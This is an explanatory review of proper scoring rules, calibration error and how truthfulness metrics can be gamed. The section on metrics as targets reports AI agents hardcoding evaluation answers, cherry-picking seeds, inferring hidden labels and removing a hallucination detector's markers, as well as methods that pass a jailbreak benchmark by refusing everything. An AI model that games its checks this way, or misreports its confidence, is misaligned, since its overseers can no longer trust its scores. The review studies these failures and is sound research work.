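# Proper Scoring Rules and the Gaming of Truthfulness and Calibration Metrics

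## Background: probability reports, calibration and optimizing a metric

A scoring rule is a function that takes a forecast and the outcome and returns a number. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

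Developers now apply scoring rules to language models, along with many looser measures of whether a model's statements are true and its confidence is reliable. Many of these looser measures are not proper, so a model can score well on them by hedging, skipping hard questions, or reporting a confidence that differs from its actual estimate.

### What a model reports

A language model can report a probability directly, such as 0.7 that a bill will pass by June. When it answers a question, it can also report a confidence, the probability that its answer is correct. Researchers can get a confidence without asking for one, because a model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate token. On a multiple-choice question, for example, they can read the probability the model assigns to the letter B. A model can also abstain by replying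 "I don't know" or something similar.

These signals do not always agree. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence, and only then told them to choose between showing the answer to a fictitious user and replacing it with "I don't know". Kumaran scored each signal by how often it was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 0.5. In four models without a reasoning stage, token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated confidence between 0.51 and 0.68. Stated confidence was better than token probabilities at predicting whether the model would later abstain, by as much as 0.26 on the same scale.

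That gap could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its stated confidence falls below some cutoff. Stated confidence would then predict abstention very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness, which suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to stand by an answer, whether or not it is correct. Experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fit this interpretation. Stated confidence and confidence from token probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped to predict abstention after controlling for the other. Stated confidence is nonetheless the preferred signal for abstention in *I-CALM*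 (2026), because a model can express it and act on it within a single response, and because it is easy to obtain when users cannot see token probabilities.

The theory of scoring rules assumes that a forecaster has a belief, expressed as a probability p, and reports a probability r that may differ from p. We can't observe p directly in a language model, and the obvious candidates for it have different values. The mathematical results still hold, because they only establish which r scores best for each possible p. A claim that a model misreported its belief is harder to support, because it requires evidence about p that no score can provide.

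### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives probability r happen a fraction r of the time. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a neural network for tumour diagnosis. If the network is calibrated, 40% of the segments it rates at 40% should turn out malignant, so a doctor can read the rating as the probability of malignancy.

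Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose that half of a long series of events have a true probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Overall, half of the events happen. Here are four forecasters for the series:

| Forecaster | Reports | Share of events that happen | Calibrated? | Informative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.5 every time | 50% | yes | no |
| Informed | 0.2 or 0.8, matching the true probability | 20% after "0.2", 80% after "0.8" | yes | yes |
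| Overconfident | 0 for the 0.2 events, 1 for the 0.8 events | 20% after "0", 80% after "1" | no | yes |
| Random | 0.2 or 0.8 by coin flip | 50% after either report | no | no |

Informativeness is how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. Suppose a precaution costs 3 and prevents a loss of 10. Over 100 events, a user of the constant forecaster takes the precaution every time, since the expected loss of 5 exceeds the cost, and pays 300. Anyone who knew only the overall rate would have done the same. A user of the informed forecaster takes the precaution only for the 50 likely events, which costs 150, and accepts about ten losses among the others, which cost about 100, for a total of about 250.

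A user of the overconfident forecaster makes the same choices and pays the same 250. But if the price of the precaution falls to 1, the best choice is to take it every time, for a total of 100, and users of both calibrated forecasters do so. A user of the overconfident forecaster trusts the reports of 0, goes without protection half the time, and pays 150. At that price, the informed but miscalibrated forecaster leaves its user worse off than the ignorant one does.

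Statisticians have long known that calibration is a poor measure of accuracy, a point Hartline and colleagues trace to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. The example is usually about weather, such as the forecaster in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every day of the year in a place where it rains on 30% of days. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), a table of historical averages can be as well calibrated as a perfect simulation of the atmosphere; the two differ only in the information behind them.

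The usual advice, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) credits to Gneiting and colleagues, is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, so 0.8 is sharper than 0.5. The calibration condition matters because a forecaster can be sharp without having any information about the outcome. For example, the random forecaster in the table is exactly as sharp as the informed one.

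### Honest reporting as the best policy

Economists call a rule incentive compatible when honesty is the most rewarding policy under it. Many rules that look sensible fail this test. For example, suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 and reports r scores r with probability 0.8 and 1 − r with probability 0.2, which averages 0.2 + 0.6r. The honest report averages 0.68 and a report of certainty averages 0.8, so the rule encourages overconfidence.

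Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on scoring rules, applies the idea of incentives to neural networks by modeling predictors as rational agents, because training makes them behave as if they were minimizing the training loss, whatever happens inside them. Hartline and colleagues also give an interpretation that does not treat the predictor as an agent. Under a truthful measure, the predictor that outputs the true probabilities has the lowest expected error, so a developer who ranks predictors by that measure has reason to trust the ranking. Under an untruthful measure, the developer may discard that predictor and keep a worse one.

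The damage a flawed metric does also depends on how hard someone optimizes it. A short training run may never reach the report that scores best, in which case the flaw does little damage.

### How a metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes this history.

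Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains a simple model in which the measure equals the goal (quality) plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the law holds only very weakly. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top scorers, because the highest scores mostly belong to cases with a huge error in their favour.

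The most direct way to turn a metric into a target is to train on it. In reinforcement learning, each output receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model (a second network that estimates quality) may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimizing against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

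Choosing the finished model with the best score also optimizes the metric, even though no model changes in response to the score. Wu evaluates checkpoints, the saved states of a single training run, by their calibration error. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest error would be optimizing that error. Luck can also inflate the best score. If 150 equally good models are scored with independent, normally distributed noise, the top score is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value.

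In an automated research system, a coding agent gets a dataset, an evaluation script and a file it may edit. It changes the file, runs the script and keeps the change if the score improved, sometimes for hundreds of rounds with nobody watching. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran this loop three times each with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a production task, identifying Quran verses in noisy speech transcripts. Codex's error scores were about ten times lower than Claude Code's, largely because it wrote the answers to individual evaluation items into its program. Its programs contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers per run, while Claude Code's contained none.

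The researchers then repeated the study with a hidden test set. They also withheld expected answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the split, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorizing stopped, and the gap in scores disappeared. On unseen data, Codex's programs did better on the main parts of the task, with an error of 0.085 compared with 0.121 for the other agent's, so Codex had done real work as well as gaming the open metric. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, it is unclear which one stopped the memorizing.

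Such systems already optimize measures of calibration and abstention. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of Claude agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. One was concealing uncertainty. The agents' target for this behaviour combined three benchmarks, including one for abstention and one for expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency). For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. This is decent evidence that optimizing a metric can improve what it is meant to measure.

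But it seems to depend on having several metrics. When Chen and colleagues gave teams only one benchmark for resisting jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), the winning methods barely changed the average score on the refusal benchmarks that the teams had not optimized for. Methods could also score well by refusing everything. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed.

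Agents also exploit the measurement itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let nine agents make unlimited submissions to a scoring server. Agents cherry-picked lucky random seeds and worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a self-modifying agent whose task was to stop hallucinating tool use scored highly without solving the problem, because it removed the markers that the hallucination detector relied on.

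More optimization does not always bring more gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), selecting agents by a numeric grade produced successive agents that cheated less on a separate programming task. The original agent cheated 55% of the time, and later agents cheated 39% and then 32% of the time. The experiment does not show which of the many rewrites caused the drop.

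### Three separate questions about a score

Goodhart's law does not identify what is wrong with a particular metric. For scores of truthfulness and calibration, it helps to ask separately whether the score rewards honest reports, whether it rewards knowing more, and whether the outcome it records matches the truth.

A metric can reward knowledge without rewarding honesty. Consider the rule that uses the reported probability of the actual outcome as the score. On the series of 0.2 and 0.8 events, an informed forecaster who exaggerates to 0 and 1 scores 0.8 on average, while someone who knows only the overall rate scores 0.5. But the informed forecaster would score lower by reporting honestly. A measure of calibration alone gives no credit for the informed forecaster's extra knowledge, because over a long enough series, honest reports of 0.2 and 0.8 show no calibration error, and neither does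 reporting the overall rate every time.

A score that rewards both honesty and knowledge can still reward misreporting if the recorded outcome is false. Suppose an answer key marks a popular but false claim as true. A model is 95% sure that the claim is false and 90% sure that the key marks it true. If a strictly proper rule takes its outcomes from the key, the model maximizes its expected score by reporting a probability of 0.9 that the claim is true, although its own probability is 0.05. Another strictly proper rule would not help, because it would use the same wrong answer.

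## Strictly proper scoring rules and what they guarantee

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters often find it easier to predict how a forecast will affect their score than to predict the weather. Forecasters who notice this may start "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expect. Brier doubted that a scoring scheme could prevent this in general, but thought it possible when forecasters state probabilities.

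To state propriety exactly, let S(r, x) be the penalty for a report r when the outcome is x, which is 1 or 0. A forecaster with belief p then expects a penalty of

L(r) = p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if L(r) ≥ L(p) for every belief p and every r, and strictly proper if L(r) > L(p) whenever r ≠ p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, extend the definition to forecasts of any quantity by replacing r and p with probability distributions. They trace the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the general idea to Good in 1952.

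Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the honest report maximizes a forecaster's expected score, but a rule that is merely proper can give the forecaster no reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster earns a point whenever the report is on the correct side of 0.5. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, the honest report earns the maximum of 0.7 points on average, but so do reports of 0.51 and 1. A rule that gives every report the same score is also proper.

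### Deriving the honest report

The Brier score charges (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not, so the expected penalty is

L(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Its derivative is 2(r − p), which is negative for reports below p and positive for reports above it. The expected penalty therefore falls until r reaches p and rises from there. Multiplying out the squares gives a more useful form:

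L(r) = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's report does not affect p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. Reporting r instead of p adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty.

The logarithmic score charges −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. In other words, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually occurred. Developers pretrain language models on this score, applied to the next token of a text. The expected penalty is

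L(r) = −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r),

and its derivative is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)). This has the same sign as r − p, so the minimum is again at r = p. The cost of misreporting is p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Here are the expected penalties for a forecaster whose belief is 0.7, with absolute error added for comparison:

| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
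| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Absolute error is the distance between the report and the outcome. It equals 1 minus the probability given to the actual outcome, so it is the penalty version of the earlier rule that rewarded exaggeration. It is improper because an honest report doesn't always minimize the expected penalty. With a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The best report is 1 for any belief above 0.5 and 0 for any belief below 0.5, so someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure should give the same report. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, notes that this kind of rule elicits the median of a quantity. When the quantity can only be 0 or 1, its median is also 0 or 1, unless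 the two are equally likely.

Specialists have proposed scores with the same flaw. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1999 weather score that adds up the forecast probability near the observed value. Like absolute error, it rewards forecasters for concentrating probability on the values they think most likely.

Experiments suggest that people are slow to exploit an improper rule. Nelson and Bessler (1989) paid subjects for probability forecasts after screening them for linear utility, meaning that each extra dollar was worth the same to them. Under an improper rule, subjects who forecast over many periods behaved as the theory predicts, but inexperienced subjects could miss the best strategy early on. In a more recent experiment, Healy and Kagel had pairs of subjects agree on a report in a chat window, and looked in the chats for plans to misreport. In preliminary results for a rule equivalent to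 absolute error, only one of more than 30 subjects brought up misreporting, and that subject's partner dismissed the idea. A training run scores a model many thousands of times, which is closer to forecasting over many periods, so the rarity of misreporting in short experiments is weak evidence that a model trained on an improper rule will report truthfully.

### What strictly proper rules have in common

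The Brier and logarithmic scores are two of infinitely many proper scoring rules, all of which are described by one theorem. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterized the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, Hendrickson and Buehler extended the result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it in 2007. The version most people cite is from a 1971 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage.

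Healy explains the theorem with a menu of bets. Suppose a forecaster can choose between $100 if an event happens, $100 if it does not, and $75 either way. A forecaster who cares only about the average payment takes the first bet if their belief is above 0.75, the second if it is below 0.25, and the sure $75 in between. The choice reveals which of three ranges the belief falls in. Adding more bets makes the ranges narrower, and with a suitable continuous menu the choice reveals the exact belief. A scoring rule is such a menu, because each possible report sets one payment if the event happens and another if it does not.

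On a graph with the belief on the horizontal axis and the expected payment on the vertical axis, each bet is a straight line. The forecaster picks whichever line is highest at their own belief. Together, the highest lines trace out a curve G that bends upwards, which mathematicians call convex. In a proper rule, the line for report r is a tangent that touches the curve at r. Written as a reward (the penalty with its sign reversed), every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has the form

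R(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r),

where G is convex and G′ is its slope. Conversely, every convex G gives a proper rule, leaving aside technicalities at 0 and 1.

The proof compares the convex curve G with its tangents. A forecaster with belief p who reports r has an expected score of G(r) + G′(r)(p − r), which is the height at p of the tangent drawn at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, which scores G(p) on average. If the curve has no straight stretches, the tangent drawn at any other report is strictly lower at p, and the rule is strictly proper. The gap at p between the curve and the tangent is the expected score lost by misreporting, which Wu and others call the Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). At a belief of 0.7, the curve is at −0.21 and the tangent drawn at 1 is at −0.30, which matches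 the penalties in the table.

Savage discussed the practical side in the paper's last section, which is quoted at length in Sono's Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006). In one of Savage's examples, an oil company gives its geologist a small share of profits and losses and promises to use the geologist's probabilities in its decisions. The geologist then has no reason to report false probabilities, because by the geologist's own estimates they would lead the company to worse decisions. Savage observed that any proper scoring rule is mathematically equivalent to a share in some business. If the business has the same best decision for a whole range of beliefs, G is linear over that range, and the geologist has no positive incentive to distinguish between those beliefs.

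### How the Brier score rewards knowledge

Convexity also means that an honest forecaster gets a better expected score by knowing more. In the earlier series of 0.2 and 0.8 events, the constant forecaster's expected score is G(0.5), while the informed forecaster's is the average of G(0.2) and G(0.8), which is higher. With the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.25 for the constant forecaster and 0.16 for the informed one.

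Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, published a formula in 1973 that separates the sources of this difference. Group the forecasts by report. Let f be the share of events that happen in a group and b the share that happen overall. Then

Brier score = average of (r − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The average of (r − f)² is a calibration error. The average of (f − b)² measures informativeness, and the formula subtracts it because informative forecasts deserve a lower penalty. The remaining part, b(1 − b), is the variance of the outcomes, which is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events. The four forecasters for the 0.2 and 0.8 events compare as follows:

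| Forecaster | Calibration error | Informativeness | Outcome variance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Informed (0.2 or 0.8) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident (0 or 1) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | infinite |
| Random (0.2 or 0.8 by coin flip) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.92 |

The constant and informed forecasters both have a calibration error of 0, and Brier warned in 1950 that good calibration is not enough to show that forecasts are useful. The forecasts in his paper were not well calibrated either. Across 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when forecasters gave a probability of at least 0.8. Brier reported that colleagues criticized the score at first, partly because they were disappointed to find how seldom they could predict rain with confidence.

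Savage's extreme case of an informative but miscalibrated forecaster is the "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a tiny probability to what happens and to nothing else. Anyone who spotted the pattern could reverse the forecasts to predict every outcome. In a series where half of the events happen, a perfect fool who reports only 0 and 1 has the highest possible informativeness, 0.25, but a calibration error of 1, and so gets the worst possible Brier score.

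The table also shows that strictly proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. The Brier score ranks the overconfident forecaster above the constant one, and the logarithmic score reverses them. Both rank the informed forecaster first, as they must, because that forecaster reports the true probabilities. Strict propriety does not determine how to rank forecasters who don't report the true probabilities.

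Outcome variance makes it hard to compare scores across sets of questions. A mediocre rain forecaster in a desert may get a better Brier score than an excellent one in a changeable climate. Meteorologists often correct for this with a skill score, which compares the forecaster to a reference forecast, such as the historical average. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's penalty to the reference forecast's penalty. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

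For example, suppose an event has a historical rate of 0.1 and the forecaster also believes the probability is 0.1. The honest report is identical to the reference, so its skill is 0 whatever happens. A report of 0.001 has an expected skill of about 0.88, because the reference's penalty is 0.81 if the event happens but only 0.01 if it does not, and dividing by 0.01 greatly magnifies small improvements. Murphy showed that the gain from hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts if one averages the penalties before dividing. Dividing question by question and then averaging keeps the full incentive to misreport. Subtracting the reference's penalty leaves the forecaster's incentives unchanged, because the forecaster's report does not affect that penalty.

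### The size of the incentive

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, misreporting a belief by d raises the expected score by d². A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting honestly, and misreporting by 0.05 adds only 0.0025. A difference this small is easily lost in random variation. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.75 and another 0.7 on a long run of independent events whose true probability is 0.7. It takes about 1,300 events before the honest forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error.

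The penalty is so small because slightly wrong reports do little harm to the people who use them. If each user can buy a precaution for some fraction q of the loss it prevents, and does so when the reported probability exceeds q, then raising the report from 0.7 to 0.75 changes the decision only for users whose q lies between those two numbers. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is one user in twenty, and for those users buying and not buying were almost equally good. The average harm across all users is 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.00125 of the loss, exactly half of the Brier penalty.

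Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by Schervish that generalizes this. Essentially every proper rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a way of weighting the possible values of q. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the logarithmic score gives each a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. The difference matters most for rare events. If a forecaster believes that a disaster has a probability of 0.01 but reports 0.001, the misreport raises the expected penalty by about 0.00008 under the Brier score and 0.014 under the logarithmic score, about 170 times as much. For small errors near 0.5, the increase under the logarithmic score is only about twice that under the Brier score.

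That sensitivity comes with an unbounded penalty. A wrong answer given with probability 0.999 receives a penalty of 6.9, and a single wrong answer given with certainty makes the average penalty infinite, however many questions there are. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1. (Brier's original formula added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2.) An evaluator can cap the logarithmic penalty by treating every report above 0.99 as 0.99 and every report below 0.01 as 0.01. But then a forecaster who is 99.5% sure does equally well with any report from 0.99 to 1, so the rule is no longer strictly proper.

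The logarithmic score can also be unbounded in the forecaster's favour. When the forecast is a density over the real numbers, the score uses the height of the density at the observed value, and a narrow spike can be arbitrarily high while containing little probability. The rule is strictly proper for continuous quantities, but if the possible values are discrete, forecasters can put spikes on them. The targets in a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty were not continuous, and Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up there.

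Keeping a rule's payments between 0 and 1 limits how strong its incentive to report truthfully can be. Healy measures the incentive's local strength by the curvature of G, and shows that a bounded rule has a fixed total of curvature to spread over the beliefs from 0 to 1. The quadratic rule, which is the Brier score turned into a reward, spreads it evenly, so every other bounded rule has a weaker incentive than the quadratic rule at some belief.

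Savage pointed out that an ideal subject gives the same answer under every strictly proper rule, even for extremely small payments. Real people may not think hard for so little money. Larger payments help, but Savage warned that they also lead people to report numbers that partly reflect their attitude to money. Savage hoped that small or purely symbolic payments, on top of an expert's normal fee, would be enough.

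### The premises of the guarantee

What a strictly proper rule guarantees is that the report that scores best in expectation is the forecaster's own belief. It does not guarantee that the belief is accurate, or even that the forecaster has a definite one. Savage considered vagueness a major obstacle to finding one's own probabilities, though many people who had practised with scoring rules felt that it helped. The guarantee also depends on five premises, each of which can fail:

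1. The forecaster maximizes its expected score. The derivations above find the report with the lowest average penalty, and a forecaster with some other aim need not choose it. For a trained model, Wu adds a further condition: training on a proper score leads to the best possible predictor only if the model is able to represent that predictor.
2. The grader scores every question. The expected penalty covers both outcomes, and the forecaster has to pay it whatever the report.
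3. The recorded outcome is the real one. Strictly speaking, p in the formulas is the probability of the recorded outcome, as in the earlier example of the false answer key.
4. The report does not affect the outcome. Taking the derivative with respect to r treats p as fixed while r varies.
5. Nothing else is at stake. The expected penalty contains no other reward or cost that depends on the report.

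The derivations also take the event as given, whereas a model that answers a question usually chooses the answer as well as the confidence.

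## Why expected calibration error rewards misreporting

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster reports and how often the events happen. It is almost certainly the most used measure of calibration in machine learning, as Chidambaram and Ge observe in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024). ECE doesn't measure how informative forecasts are, so a forecaster who knows very little can get a perfect score. On a finite sample, it also counts chance deviations from the true probabilities as miscalibration, so reporting those probabilities can score worse than deliberately misreporting them.

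### Exact and binned versions

To compute ECE, group the forecasts by report. If n of the T forecasts have the report r, and a share f of those n events happen, then

ECE = sum over all reports of (n/T) × |r − f|.

For a language model that answers questions, r is usually its confidence in an answer, and the event is that the answer is correct. Here is the calculation for ten forecasts:

| Report | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of forecasts |
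| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.17.

This exact version puts reports of 0.70 and 0.71 in different groups, so evaluators usually compute a binned version. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and compare the average report in each bin with the share of its events that happened. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, the gaps are 0.08 and 0.18, and each bin holds half of the ten forecasts, so the ECE is 0.13. With a single bin, the average report is 0.55, the observed frequency is 0.6, and the ECE is 0.05. Merging bins can lower the error but never raise it, because reports that are too high cancel out reports that are too low.

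### A perfect score without information

With unlimited data, ECE is zero for every calibrated forecaster, including the informed forecaster and the constant forecaster from the earlier series of events with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.

In this case, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities loses nothing by reporting them. But real models don't know them, and their honest confidence is usually somewhat miscalibrated. Such a model can lower its ECE by reporting its overall accuracy every time, because it has only one number to get right. Both *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) warn that this base-rate strategy looks well calibrated, and both use the Brier score alongside ECE.

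Chidambaram and Ge tried the strategy on an image classifier that chooses among 1,000 categories. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence for each of 40,000 others. For comparison, they applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single fitted parameter.

| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
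| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Constant | 85.14% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The constant's ECE was less than a tenth of that of temperature scaling. The trick doesn't change accuracy, because the classifier's answers stay the same. It does show up as a rise in the two proper scores, though part of that rise comes from the researchers' choice to split the remaining probability equally among the other 999 categories. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential calibration papers that report little besides accuracy and ECE, including early studies of question-answering language models.

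A model can also report nearly constant confidence without anyone intending it. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), all of Qwen2-VL's stated confidences for clean images fell into one bin. They scored 0.49 at detecting errors, where chance is 0.5. A confidence signal taken from inside the model scored 0.92 on the same predictions, yet the calibration plots for the two signals looked the same. A constant report also stays calibrated only while accuracy does not change. In one low-light condition, the ECE of stated confidence rose to 0.65, although the ECE of the internal signal was almost as high, at 0.61.

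The problem isn't limited to constant reports. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals with ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, which were statistically indistinguishable. But a signal based on consensus in a model's behaviour had more than twice the informativeness of stated confidence. (The ECE figures come from a different set of questions for each signal, so they are not a perfectly matched comparison.)

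### When the true probabilities score badly

On a finite sample, ECE can penalize even a forecaster who knows every probability exactly. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports them never gives the same number twice, so every report is in a group by itself. The observed frequency in each group is either 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the report. The ECE is therefore at least 1/3, and it averages about 0.48, however many forecasts there are.

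A forecaster who reports 0.5 every time puts all the events in one group. The ECE is then the distance between 0.5 and the share of events that happened, which averages about 0.4/√T for T events, or 0.04 for 100 events and 0.004 for 10,000. A forecaster who reports 0.6 every time is miscalibrated but still gets an ECE of only about 0.1. So in this example ECE does not even rank forecasters correctly by calibration.

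When no report repeats, ECE is the average distance between report and outcome. This is absolute error, the improper rule that rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who had to give a different number every time would do best to push them all towards 0 or 1, which would lower ECE from 0.48 to about 0.42. Giving the same number every time would lower it much more.

Hartline and colleagues prove that this kind of pooling, which replaces every report with the average report, never raises the ECE, whatever the reports and outcomes. ECE is calculated by adding up report minus outcome within each group, summing the absolute values of these totals, and dividing by T. If every report is the average, there is only one group, and its total is the sum of the old totals, in which positive and negative values cancel. For the ten forecasts in the first table, replacing every report with the average of 0.55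 lowers the exact ECE from 0.17 to 0.05, and the forecaster can do this without knowing anything about the outcomes.

The result also covers measures designed to be less erratic than ECE. If a forecaster changes a hundred reports of 0.5 to a hundred slightly different numbers, the exact ECE can jump, because one group of identical reports becomes a hundred groups. Kakade and Foster's smooth calibration error, from 2008, avoids such jumps. It gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1 that can change only gradually with the report. The error is the largest average of weight × (report − outcome) that such weights can produce.

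The weights on the forecasts can all be 1 or all be −1, so the smooth error is at least as large as the gap between the average report and the overall frequency. For a constant report, it equals that gap. The distance to calibration is roughly the smallest average change that would make the reports calibrated. It is also at least as large as the gap, because calibrated reports must average to the overall frequency.

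Two independent events are enough to show the effect. Suppose their true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and compare honest reports with reporting 0.5 twice:

| Which events happen | Probability | ECE, honest | ECE, constant | Smooth error, honest | Smooth error, constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the likelier one | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.063 | 0 |
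| Only the less likely one | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.234 | 0.188 |

Both measures give the constant reports a lower error than the honest ones, whereas the expected Brier penalty is lower for the honest reports (0.188) than for the constant ones (0.25). The smooth error still limits the gain from misreporting, and Hartline and colleagues describe it as approximately truthful when the forecaster makes every report before seeing any outcome.

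### Misreporting to make up for bad luck

A forecaster who sees outcomes as they occur has another way to misreport. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example from repeated triples of a random bit, a certain 0 and a certain 1. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) presents it as three long blocks, which makes it easier to follow.

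A forecaster knows in advance that 100 fair coin tosses will be followed by 100 events that certainly won't happen and then 100 that certainly will. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 for each toss, 0 for each event in the second block and 1 for each in the third. If 56 of the tosses come up heads, the reports of 0.5 differ from the observed frequency by 0.06. They make up a third of the sample, so the ECE is 0.02.

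A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the tosses and sees the 56 heads. It then reports 0.5 for 12 of the events it knows won't happen, and tells the truth about the rest. Exactly half of the 112 events with a report of 0.5 have now happened, so the ECE is zero. If the tosses had produced too few heads, the forecaster would have misreported some of the certain events in the third block instead. Anyone who relied on the 12 false reports would have prepared for events that could not happen. Under the Brier score, each false report would have received a penalty of 0.25, raising the forecaster's average penalty from 0.083 to 0.093.

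In the original version, the forecaster makes the correction right after each toss. Haghtalab and colleagues also describe a variant in which every coin has a different bias. The honest forecaster never reports the same probability for two coins, so its ECE is at least 1/12 however long the series is. The strategic forecaster reports 0.5 for every coin, offsets each result with a false report about an event whose outcome is certain, and again gets an ECE of zero.

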